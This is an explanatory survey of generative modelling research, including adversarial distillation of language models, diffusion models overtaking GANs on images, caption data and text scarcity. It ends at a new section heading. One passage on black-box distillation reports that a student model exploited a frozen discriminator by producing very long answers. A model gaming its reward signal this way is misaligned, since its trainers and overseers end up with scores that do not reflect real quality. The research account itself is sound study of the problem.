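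*InitialGAN* (2022) reported that a language GAN starting from completely random weights could beat maximum likelihood training. It also identified a limitation that better rewards wouldn't remove. A text GAN has to generate its training samples one token at a time, so it can't use the transformer's ability to train on all positions at once. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, the generator needs 1,024 sequential passes before the discriminator can evaluate the result. The paper acknowledges that this restricts language GANs on large datasets.

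In 2019, the year of ScratchGAN, GPT-2 was already learning from millions of web pages. An adversarial model would have needed far more sequential computation to process the same text, and would have received a less informative training signal from it. This is probably the main reason that promising small experiments did not lead to a large adversarial language model.

### Discriminators for pretrained language models

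Adversarial training has since returned to language models. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes its recent focus as robustness and alignment "rather than generation from scratch".

Distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, is one such use. If the teacher is a commercial model that provides only text, the student can't copy its token probabilities. The usual solution is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added a discriminator that learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. Its loss is

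$$-\log\sigma\bigl(D(y_{\text{teacher}})-D(y_{\text{student}})\bigr)$$

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Like R3GAN's relativistic loss, it depends only on the difference between two scores, and it worked better than the original GAN loss. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with above-average scores more probable.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale where 50 means parity with its own:

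| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher scored 51.7. Human judges also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons. The discriminator had to keep learning alongside the student. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

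Every student in the table was already a capable assistant, and the discriminator started as a copy of the student. This removes much of the difficulty that earlier text GANs faced. A pretrained model's eight answers are all fluent, so differences between their scores can reflect something more useful than whether the text is gibberish, and the discriminator doesn't have to learn the language first. Even then, Chi and colleagues needed to warm up both models. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with both warm-ups, 49.7 without first being fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, and 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, which was slightly below plain fine-tuning.

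Experiments from 2026 suggest that a discriminator is better at teaching style than ability. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model to fix bugs in programs. When they multiplied a reward for passing tests by a discriminator's estimate of how likely it was that a person wrote the fix, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent and the edits stayed small, like human ones. With the discriminator's reward alone, the edits were small but accuracy did not improve. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise warns that a discriminator trained only to separate expert answers from a model's own tends to pick up style. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports strong reasoning from training on expert answers alone, but its critic is a language model that learns to reason before it judges.

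The advantage of adversarial distillation over plain fine-tuning depends on the student and the judge. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with two students and three automated judges, and found an average advantage of between 0.1 and 2.4 points. They gained another 1.0 to 2.0 points by also training the discriminator on the student's past answers, so that it could still detect the student's earlier mistakes.

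Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the discriminator in *SODA*. They collected one answer per prompt from the untrained student, paired it with the teacher's answer, and trained the student to prefer the teacher's. This method matched or beat adversarial distillation in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster. It relies on the teacher's answers almost always being better than the student's, which is likely when a small model learns from a much larger one.

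## How did diffusion models overtake GANs on images?

By the end of 2020, diffusion models had matched the best GANs on CIFAR-10's small photographs but still trailed them on larger, more varied pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol closed the gap within a year in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). They suspected that GANs' lead came partly from two advantages besides the adversarial objective. Researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures, and users could trade variety for better individual pictures by restricting the generator's noise inputs to typical values. Dhariwal and Nichol set out to give diffusion models both.

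### A U-Net with borrowed parts

"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" started from DDPM's U-Net and changed one feature at a time, training each version on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. After 1.2 million training steps, the original design had an FID of 13.21. Using BigGAN's layers to shrink and enlarge the image inside the network lowered this by 1.21. Using four parallel attention heads instead of one lowered it by 0.82, and adding attention at two more resolutions lowered it by 0.66. Combining all three changes brought FID down to 10.21. A deeper, narrower network also helped, but it took longer to reach the same quality, so the paper left it out.

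Dhariwal and Nichol also tested how best to feed the noise level and the class into each block of layers. Using this information to rescale the block's activations, much as StyleGAN does, gave a better FID (13.06) than DDPM's method of adding it (15.08). Much of the improvement in the diffusion network therefore came from designs developed for GANs.

### Classifier guidance

Trading variety for quality was harder. A language model's user can do this by lowering the temperature, but the nearest equivalents for diffusion, such as adding less noise at each step, only made the pictures blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol instead trained a second network, a classifier for noisy images.

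By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class y is proportional to p(x)p(y|x). Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the sampler can follow the diffusion model's score plus the classifier's gradient, multiplied by a guidance scale s:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

Each step then moves the picture slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's confidence in the requested class. With a scale of s = 1 and a diffusion model trained without labels, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50 per cent chance of belonging to that class, but they did not look like it until the scale was increased.

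The guidance scale s raises the classifier's probability to the power s. Suppose the diffusion model gives two pictures equal probability, and the classifier gives one a 90 per cent chance of showing a corgi and the other 50 per cent. Guidance favours the first by 1.8 to 1 at s = 1 and by about 357 to 1 at s = 10. A higher scale therefore produces more typical members of a class and fewer unusual ones, which raises precision and lowers recall.

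The best results came from guiding a diffusion model that already received the class as an input:

| ImageNet size | BigGAN-deep: FID | Diffusion, unguided: FID | Diffusion, guided: FID | BigGAN-deep: precision / recall | Diffusion, guided: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.59 |
| 256 pixels | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.82 / 0.52 |
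| 512 pixels | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 0.88 / 0.29 | 0.87 / 0.42 |

Without guidance, diffusion roughly matched BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, at 128 pixels and did clearly worse at the two larger sizes. With guidance, diffusion had the better FID at every size and much higher recall. Its samples included kinds of picture missing from BigGAN-deep's, such as a single flamingo or a tench without a person holding it.

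Diffusion's lead over GANs had limits. When Dhariwal and Nichol varied the trade-off between diversity and fidelity for both models at 128 pixels, BigGAN-deep could still reach a higher precision than guided diffusion. Another GAN, LOGAN, had a published FID of 3.36 at that size, much closer than BigGAN-deep's to guided diffusion's 2.97.

### Compute, size and labels

At 256 pixels, the guided model took 962 V100-days to train (a V100-day is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip). Dhariwal and Nichol estimated 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep, roughly converted from figures for a different chip. But extra training compute doesn't explain the whole lead. Dhariwal and Nichol also guided a 64-pixel model and enlarged its pictures with a second diffusion model, and the pair reached an FID of 4.93 after 126 V100-days of training.

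Diffusion models needed much more computation to generate an image. The guided model took 250 passes through the network per image, while BigGAN-deep took one. A faster sampler reduced the 250 passes to 25 and still had a better FID than BigGAN-deep at 256 pixels, at 5.44. At 128 and 512 pixels, it only matched BigGAN-deep.

The ImageNet results don't isolate the effect of the denoising objective, because the architecture, compute and guidance changed too. Guided diffusion also relied on ImageNet's labels, so its win doesn't demonstrate an advantage of training on unlabelled data. BigGAN-deep used the same labels, but guided diffusion used them to train both the diffusion model and the classifier that guided it.

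Dhariwal and Nichol's tests on LSUN, a collection of single-subject photographs, come closer to isolating the effect of the training objective, because they used neither labels nor guidance. On horses, diffusion had an FID of 2.57 after 116 V100-days of training, and StyleGAN2 had 3.84 after 130. On cats, diffusion had 5.57 after 92 V100-days, and StyleGAN2 had 7.25 after 115. Diffusion also had higher precision and recall on both. This is good evidence that its advantage did not depend on labels or on more training compute. But the diffusion model was about nine times as large, with 552 million parameters to StyleGAN2's 59 million, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It also needed 1,000 passes through its network to generate each image.

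### Guidance without a classifier

FID relies on an ImageNet classifier, so a sampler guided by a classifier's gradient might improve its score by exploiting weaknesses that classifiers share. Ho and Salimans (2022) tested this in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* by removing the classifier from the guidance.

Their method trains one network to denoise both with and without the condition c, which can be a class or a caption. For 10 or 20 per cent of training examples, the program replaces the condition with a blank. At each sampling step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with c and once with the blank, and the sampler combines the predictions:

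$$\tilde\varepsilon=(1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

The guidance strength w controls how far the sampler goes beyond the conditional prediction, exaggerating the difference the condition makes. If the network predicts a noise value of 0.5 with the condition and 0.3 without it, then w = 3 gives 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a condition c given an image x is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x). The difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is therefore the gradient of an implicit classifier's log-probability, so it can replace a classifier. This is only approximate with real networks, because the difference between their estimated scores need not be the gradient of any actual classifier.

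On ImageNet at 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, the strength had a large effect:

| Guidance strength w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The Inception score rewards pictures that clearly belong to one class and doesn't measure variety within the class, so it keeps rising as guidance gets stronger. FID penalises lost variety, so it improves with a little guidance and then gets much worse. Strongly guided pictures also had over-saturated colours.

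Making two predictions doubles the computation in each step. With 128 steps, and so 256 passes through the network, the best FID was 3.02, almost the same as the 2.97 Dhariwal and Nichol got with 250. Guidance therefore doesn't need classifier gradients to get a good FID. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where some kinds of example are already rare in the data.

### Moving diffusion into a latent space

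Diffusion was still expensive because every step processed every pixel, including detail too faint to see. Rombach and colleagues therefore separated the compression of fine detail from the generation of content:

1. Train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that restores it. Its training combines a measure of perceptual similarity with a discriminator that keeps the restored images sharp.
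2. Freeze the autoencoder and encode the training images. For ImageNet, the encoder turned the 196,608 numbers of a 256-pixel picture into a grid of 64 by 64 by 3, or 12,288 numbers.
3. Train a U-Net to remove noise from these compressed images, with the same squared-error loss as before.
4. To generate an image, start from noise in the latent space, remove it step by step, and run the decoder once.

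A transformer converts the words of a text prompt into a sequence of vectors. Cross-attention layers in the U-Net let each position in the compressed image use the vectors of the relevant words.

Rombach and colleagues looked for the right amount of compression by training models on one GPU for the same number of steps. A model that shrank each side of the image eightfold had an FID 38 points lower than one that worked on pixels. Part of this gap comes from batch size, since the GPU could process 64 compressed images at a time but only seven full ones. Shrinking each side 32-fold lost too much detail.

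The full-scale ImageNet model took 271 V100-days to train, compared with 962 for Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model. Its autoencoder took another 29, but several models can share one autoencoder. On an Nvidia A100, it made 0.4 images per second, compared with 0.07 for their model. With classifier-free guidance, it reached an FID of 3.60. With weaker guidance, its FID was 3.95, and it had slightly higher recall than Dhariwal and Nichol's model at almost the same precision, so the savings did not reduce quality or coverage.

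GANs beat latent diffusion on some measures. StyleGAN had the better FID on faces (4.16 against 4.98) and LSUN bedrooms (2.35 against 2.95), although its recall was no higher. Rombach and colleagues also acknowledged that their sampler was still slower than a GAN.

### From class names to prompts

Most earlier image generators gave users little choice of what to generate. A model trained on faces made only faces, and an ImageNet model accepted one of 1,000 class names. The text-to-image systems of 2022 accepted any description, such as "a shiba inu wearing a beret and black turtleneck", an example from *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022). Developers built products around these open-ended prompts and trained the models on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

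Ramesh and colleagues' system, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, converts a caption into the kind of features that CLIP would compute for a matching image, and a diffusion model then turns those features into a picture. The features fix the main content before guidance begins, so strong guidance improves the lighting and detail without pushing every picture towards the same composition. Human judges rated DALL-E 2 about as realistic as GLIDE, OpenAI's earlier diffusion system, but chose it as the more varied about 70 per cent of the time. It was worse than GLIDE at matching properties to the right objects, and struggled with prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

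Google's Imagen, described in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), was simpler. It fed the prompt into T5-XXL, a language model pretrained only on text, and used diffusion models trained to generate pictures from its output. Enlarging the language model improved the pictures more than enlarging the image network did. People asked to pick the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph picked Imagen's 39.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they couldn't tell the difference. This rose to 43.9 per cent for pictures without people. Google did not release the model, citing social biases and harmful material in its web data.

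Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was a latent diffusion model that anyone could download. Its direct predecessor, the text-to-image model in Rombach and colleagues' paper, had 1.45 billion parameters. That model's FID on COCO, a standard set of captioned everyday photographs, was 23.31 without guidance and 12.63 with it. GLIDE, which had 6 billion parameters, scored 12.24.

LAFITE, a text-to-image GAN, provides a comparison on the same test:

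| Model | Trained on COCO? | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE (GAN) | Yes | 8.12 |
| LAFITE (GAN) | No | 26.94 |
| Latent diffusion, guided | No | 12.63 |
| DALL-E 2 | No | 10.39 |
| Imagen | No | 7.27 |

LAFITE, a GAN, did well on the kind of picture it had trained on and poorly on others, while the diffusion systems coped with unfamiliar captions. That difference mattered for a product, but it is weak evidence about the training objectives because the models also differed in size. LAFITE had 75 million parameters, and Imagen's three diffusion networks had 3 billion between them. GANs also used text conditioning. LAFITE used CLIP features, and XMC-GAN encoded its captions with BERT.

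### Reusing a trained generator

A denoiser takes a damaged picture as its input, so a user can start it from a real photograph, whereas an ordinary GAN's generator takes only noise. A trained diffusion model is therefore easier to adapt to new tasks.

Inpainting, which fills in a missing part of a photograph, is an example. At each sampling step, the program can overwrite the known region with a copy of the photograph at the current noise level, so the network only has to generate the missing part. Rombach and colleagues note that even a diffusion model trained without any conditioning input can inpaint this way.

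Developers can get better results by training a diffusion model specifically for inpainting. Rombach and colleagues trained new denoisers that received the masked photograph as an extra input. In a user study, people preferred the results to those of LaMa, a specialised inpainting network, 68 per cent of the time. The largest model reached an FID of 1.50, better than the 1.82 of CoModGAN, a GAN built for the task, but a smaller diffusion model scored 2.15. A specialised GAN could therefore still compete on inpainting, but diffusion had the advantage that one general method served many tasks.

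Personalisation also reuses the ordinary training step. A developer pairs a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, with a new word and continues the denoising training on them. The model can then generate images of that dog in scenes that the photographs don't show.

To edit a real photograph with a GAN, an editor must first find the noise vector, or latent code, that makes the generator reproduce the photograph. This search is called GAN inversion, and there may be no good match if the generator doesn't cover that kind of picture. The editor must then find a direction in the latent space that produces the desired change, which according to Ramesh and colleagues takes luck and careful manual inspection. Other researchers had partly solved this second problem by using CLIP to steer GANs with text.

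Diffusion models often need inversion too, but the trained network can do it without a search. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the program can run the steps backwards from a photograph to the noise that would produce it. Dhariwal and Nichol got almost perfect reconstructions this way without guidance, but only approximate ones with strong guidance.

DALL-E 2 combined this inversion with text. To turn a winter landscape into an autumn one, the program shifts the photograph's CLIP features by the difference between the features of a winter caption and an autumn caption. It then runs the denoiser, starting from the recovered noise.

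### Learning features by generating images

Another way to avoid the search is to train an encoder together with the GAN. *A Comprehensive Survey on Pretrained Foundation Models* (2023) attributes the limited use of what GANs learn about images to their lack of an encoder. In *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning*, Donahue and Simonyan (2019) added an encoder to BigGAN to create BigBiGAN.

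BigBiGAN's discriminator tries to distinguish two kinds of pair, a real photograph with the code that the encoder computes for it and a generated image with the noise that produced it. The encoder and generator can make the two kinds indistinguishable only if each reverses the other. In practice the reversal was only approximate. Given a photograph of a dog, the system often produced a different dog of a similar breed facing the same way. This is of little use for editing, but it suggests that the encoder had learned more about content than about pixels.

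To test the features, Donahue and Simonyan trained BigBiGAN on ImageNet without labels, froze the encoder, and used labels to train a linear classifier on its output. It classified 61.3 per cent of the validation images correctly, up from 31.0 for the original 2016 method. The best competing method, which predicts one part of an image from another, scored 61.0. Better generation went with better features. In a smaller set-up, cutting the generator's width to a third lowered accuracy from 48.1 to 43.6 per cent.

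iGPT, the pixel-predicting transformer from Sutskever's talk, was the equivalent test of the predictive objective in 2020, and its features were useful too. Because it takes real pixels as input, it needed no separate encoder, whereas the GAN needed an extra network.

Feature learning of this kind contributed little to diffusion's success in 2022. DALL-E 2 relied on features from CLIP, and Imagen relied on features from T5, two models trained separately from the image generators.

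## How much did the data matter, and was it unlabelled?

DALL-E 2 used CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, and Imagen used T5, which learned from a large collection of web pages. Both could therefore draw on far more data than StyleGAN, which learned from 70,000 photographs of faces. Extra data doesn't explain why diffusion models beat GANs on ImageNet, because Dhariwal and Nichol's models trained on the same pictures and labels as BigGAN. It better explains how image models handle open-ended prompts and what language models can do.

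### From 70,000 faces to trillions of tokens

| Dataset | Size | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (StyleGAN's faces) | 70,000 images | Flickr photographs; paid workers removed statues and paintings |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million images | Web image searches; paid workers checked each picture against a class |
| BooksCorpus (GPT-1) | About 7,000 books | Unpublished novels and other books |
| WebText (GPT-2) | 8 million web pages | Pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3 |
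| GPT-3's mixture | About 500 billion tokens | Filtered web pages, a larger WebText, two sets of books and Wikipedia |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion image-text pairs | Web images and the text attached to them |

Dataset sizes are hard to compare across text and images. FFHQ's pictures are 1,024 pixels on each side and together hold about 220 billion colour values, not far short of the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on. But FFHQ contains only pictures of faces, while GPT-3's text covers almost any subject. Some GANs also trained on large datasets. BigGAN's developers, for example, also used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 300 million images.

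Text datasets have grown much larger since GPT-3. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3. In August 2026, *Motif 3* reported 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* about 8.2 trillion.

Image developers now discard most of what they collect. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes cutting about 10 billion image-text pairs to 1.3 billion. The training set in *Lens* (2026) has about 800 million images, and the one in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) has 137 million. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) cut 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million and trained a 4-billion-parameter latent diffusion model on only those. The model got competitive scores on two tests of prompt following, so a competent text-to-image model doesn't need billions of pairs if the pairs are good.

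### Captions as weak supervision

A language model can train on a web page as soon as a program has downloaded it. A denoiser can also train on pixels alone, but to learn to follow a prompt it needs pictures paired with text that somebody has to write.

Paying people to annotate images is slow. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) note in *LAION-5B* that human annotation limited COCO to 330,000 examples. Alt text on the web was a cheaper source of captions. It consists of the words a page's author attaches to an image for screen readers and for browsers that can't display it. Because web authors wrote these captions for readers and search engines rather than to train image generators, the captions are a form of weak supervision.

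Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as follows:

1. Find every image with alt text, and detect the language of the text.
2. Download the image. Discard the pair if the text has fewer than five characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes.
3. Use CLIP to turn the image and the text into two lists of features, and compute their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
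4. Discard English pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and other pairs below 0.26.

The CLIP filter removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion images. Its thresholds are rough. For the earlier *LAION-400M* (2021), the team chose 0.3 after looking at examples.

According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI collected CLIP's training pairs by looking for text that matched about 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. LAION-5B therefore depends on human captions both for its own text and for training CLIP, the model used to filter that text. The filter could easily have rejected correct captions for things that rarely appeared in CLIP's training data.

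Stable Diffusion trained on parts of LAION-5B, including a set of images that a simple model using CLIP's features had rated as attractive. Schuhmann and colleagues had recommended the dataset only for academic research. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) lists the problems found later: an estimated 700 million duplicate images, copyright conflicts, and links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, then released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs.

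Language-model developers also select and weight their training text. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on more than three passes through Wikipedia but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. *GLM-5* (2026) describes selecting useful web pages with a classifier trained partly on labels written by a language model. Such selection may count as supervision, but it doesn't require anyone to describe each document.

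### Captions written by machines

Alt text is often a poor description of the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) shows a photograph of a bathtub with the alt text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" and one of a jar of rhubarb whose alt text is a string of numbers. Even accurate captions usually name the main subject and leave out the background, the position and number of objects, and any writing in the scene.

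For DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 successor to DALL-E 2, Betker and colleagues built a captioner, a language model that predicts each token of a caption from the earlier tokens and CLIP's features for the image. After training on images and captions from the web, it tended to leave out details, as the people who wrote those captions had. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small set of long, detailed descriptions and ran it on every image in DALL-E 3's training set.

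They tested the new captions by training three identical diffusion models on the same images, one with the original captions, one with 95 per cent short synthetic captions, and one with 95 per cent long synthetic captions. They then used CLIP to score how well 50,000 generated pictures matched their descriptions. Both models trained with synthetic captions scored slightly better than the first against original captions, and much better against long synthetic ones. The small gain is more convincing, because scoring against synthetic captions favours models trained on them.

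The team kept 5 per cent of the original captions so that the model would not come to depend on quirks in the captioner's output. If every training caption began with a space, for example, the model would work badly on prompts that didn't. A model trained on long descriptions also needs long prompts, so they used GPT-4 to expand short ones. On one set of short test prompts, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged that DALL-E 3 drew 70.4 per cent correctly and DALL-E 2 drew 49.0 per cent. Betker and colleagues caution that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, which they did not test separately.

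Synthetic captions are common in newer systems. *Lens* reports that training only on long ones gave the best images. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* describes recaptioning web images with Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both images and text. The training data still includes some original captions that CLIP rated highly, because users like to add keywords such as "4k" to their prompts and captioning models don't write them. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) warns that standard captioning models often invent the writing in a picture or fail to recognise who or what it shows.

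Images with synthetic captions are still labelled, although the labels are much cheaper to produce. DALL-E 3's captioner learned to describe pictures from text that people had written, so the image generator still relied indirectly on human supervision.

### What a label is worth

Training the same generator with and without labels gives a more direct measure of how much they help. Li, Katabi and He (2023), in *Return of Unconditional Generation*, compared FIDs on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, here without guidance:

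| Diffusion model | No labels | Class labels | Generated features, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent diffusion model | 39.13 | 17.41 | 11.30 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's model | 26.21 | 10.94 | 6.24 |
| Diffusion Transformer | About 27 | 9.62 | 4.89 |

Each model's FID was more than twice as high without labels. GANs also did worse without them. BigGAN scored 38.61 without labels, while BigGAN-deep scored 6.95 with them, although BigGAN-deep was also a larger network.

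This is a large effect for a label that carries only about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000, for 1,000 equally common classes). The label probably helps so much because, under heavy noise, an unconditional model can do little better than predict the average of the whole dataset. A model given the label "goldfish" can predict the average goldfish instead, so its first steps already move towards a picture of a goldfish.

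Li and colleagues showed that this extra information doesn't have to come from people. Their method, Representation-Conditioned Generation (RCG), has three parts:

1. An encoder that has trained without labels turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Li and colleagues used MoCo v3, which learns to give similar features to altered copies of one picture and different features to different pictures.
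2. A small diffusion model learns to generate such lists from noise.
3. An image generator trains with each picture's list in place of its class label.

To make a new picture, the program generates a list of features and then an image to fit it. As the table's last column shows, these features helped all three models more than class labels did. The best results came from MAGE-L, a transformer that generates images by filling in masked tokens. RCG lowered its FID from 7.04 to 3.44, and guidance using these features lowered it to 2.15. The previous record without labels was 5.91, set by a method that had to look up real ImageNet pictures while generating. The Diffusion Transformer scores 2.27 with labels and guidance. Adding labels to RCG with guidance did not help, and its FID was 2.25.

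RCG closes the gap on ImageNet, but people chose ImageNet's classes and checked its pictures, so it is much tidier than the web. Users also can't ask for a particular subject, such as a corgi, because the method guides generation with 256 numbers that nobody could write as a prompt. Li and colleagues suggest pretraining the image generator on a large unlabelled collection and using labelled examples only to train the small feature generator.

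The usual account, that generative models succeeded by training on unlabelled data at scale, fits language models much better than image generators, which also relied on labels and captions. StyleGAN learned from unlabelled faces, whereas the diffusion models that beat BigGAN used class labels. Diffusion models also beat GANs on unlabelled images of horses and cats, which suggests that their training objective has some advantage of its own, but developers built the popular products on captioned images.

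### When the text runs short

Next-token training needs a lot of text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated that supply in *Will we run out of data?* and later updated their figures to 2024. They started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

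Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, was good enough for training, and that repeating it in training could increase its effective size up to five times. *Will we run out of data?*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimate, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens after such adjustments. Training sets had been growing about 2.4 times a year, and at that rate developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

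That date still looks possible. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-0.6B, a small Chinese model, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If a training set of that size grew 2.4 times a year, it would reach 300 trillion tokens in about two and a half years. But the two August 2026 models were trained on less text than Kimi K2 was a year earlier, so not every developer is following the trend.

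Text is already scarce for some languages and periods. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model trained on 50 billion tokens, including repeats, from a set of 39.4 billion unique tokens. The developers limited machine-translated Tamil to about 1.5 billion of the 8.8 billion tokens available because translated instructions had made an earlier model worse. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on about 2.6 passes through a collection of historical text.

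Repetition works for a while. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, use a formula from 2023 by Muennighoff and colleagues. If a model makes E passes through U unique tokens, the passes are worth as much as this many new tokens:

$$D'=U+U R\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

The constant R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15 for next-token models. At that value, four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over a dataset 3.7 times as large, and 40 passes are worth one pass over a dataset about 15 times as large, with an upper limit of 16 times however often the data is repeated.

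### Diffusion language models

A different predictive objective might get more from the same text. A masked diffusion language model hides a random share r of the tokens in a passage, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and predicts them from the rest:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1r\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde x)\right]$$

Here M is the set of hidden positions and x̃ is the passage with those positions masked. BERT always hid about 15 per cent of positions. A diffusion model also trains on passages that are almost completely hidden, so it can generate text by starting from a blank passage and filling it in over several steps.

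Masked diffusion hides different tokens on each pass through the data, so the model gets different exercises. A next-token model gets the same 10 exercises from a 10-token passage on every pass, but masked diffusion can mask that passage in 1,024 ways. However, according to earlier studies that Prabhudesai and colleagues cite, masked diffusion needs up to 16 times as much compute to match next-token training when each token appears only once.

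Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on between 25 million and 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, then began to overfit, getting worse on new text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. The researchers estimated R at about 500 for diffusion and 31 for next-token training. They found that the compute diffusion needs to catch up with next-token training grows as the amount of unique text to the power of 2.174, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much compute.

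Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same pattern on larger datasets. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters did about as well with 500 million unique tokens as a next-token model did with 1.5 billion. After 480 passes through 1 billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, compared with 41 per cent for the next-token model. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times the training compute to reach their full potential.

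The main objection is that the next-token models in these comparisons lacked proper protection against overfitting. Two standard protections are weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes through 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests:

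| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-token, standard settings | 46.8 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-token, stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Next-token, dropout | 51.3 |

This comparison is instead unfair to the diffusion model, which kept the standard settings. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. With the usual weak weight decay on 100 million tokens, they reproduced diffusion's lead, with a loss of 3.60 to the next-token model's 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the loss to 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the next-token model. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on its true loss, so the two are best regarded as level.

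Ni and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by trying dropout and masked inputs on next-token models, but neither closed the gap with diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no improvement from masking or from dropout in the attention layers. Gao and colleagues also found attention dropout of little use, but got a large gain from dropout in the network's other layers. That explains some of the disagreement, but not why Ni and colleagues' dropout tests came out differently. The test by Xu and colleagues is the fairest of the four because it strengthened regularization for both kinds of model, and it suggests that most of diffusion's reported advantage came from weak settings for the next-token models.

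Random masking may still be useful in next-token training. Xu and colleagues added a second loss, in which the model predicts the next token from a partly masked passage. This lowered the loss at every model size, even with strong weight decay, and they estimate that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the broader point that diffusion is only one way of hiding information from a model, and that nobody has shown that it is the best way when data is limited.

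## Does more compute reliably improve each kind of model?

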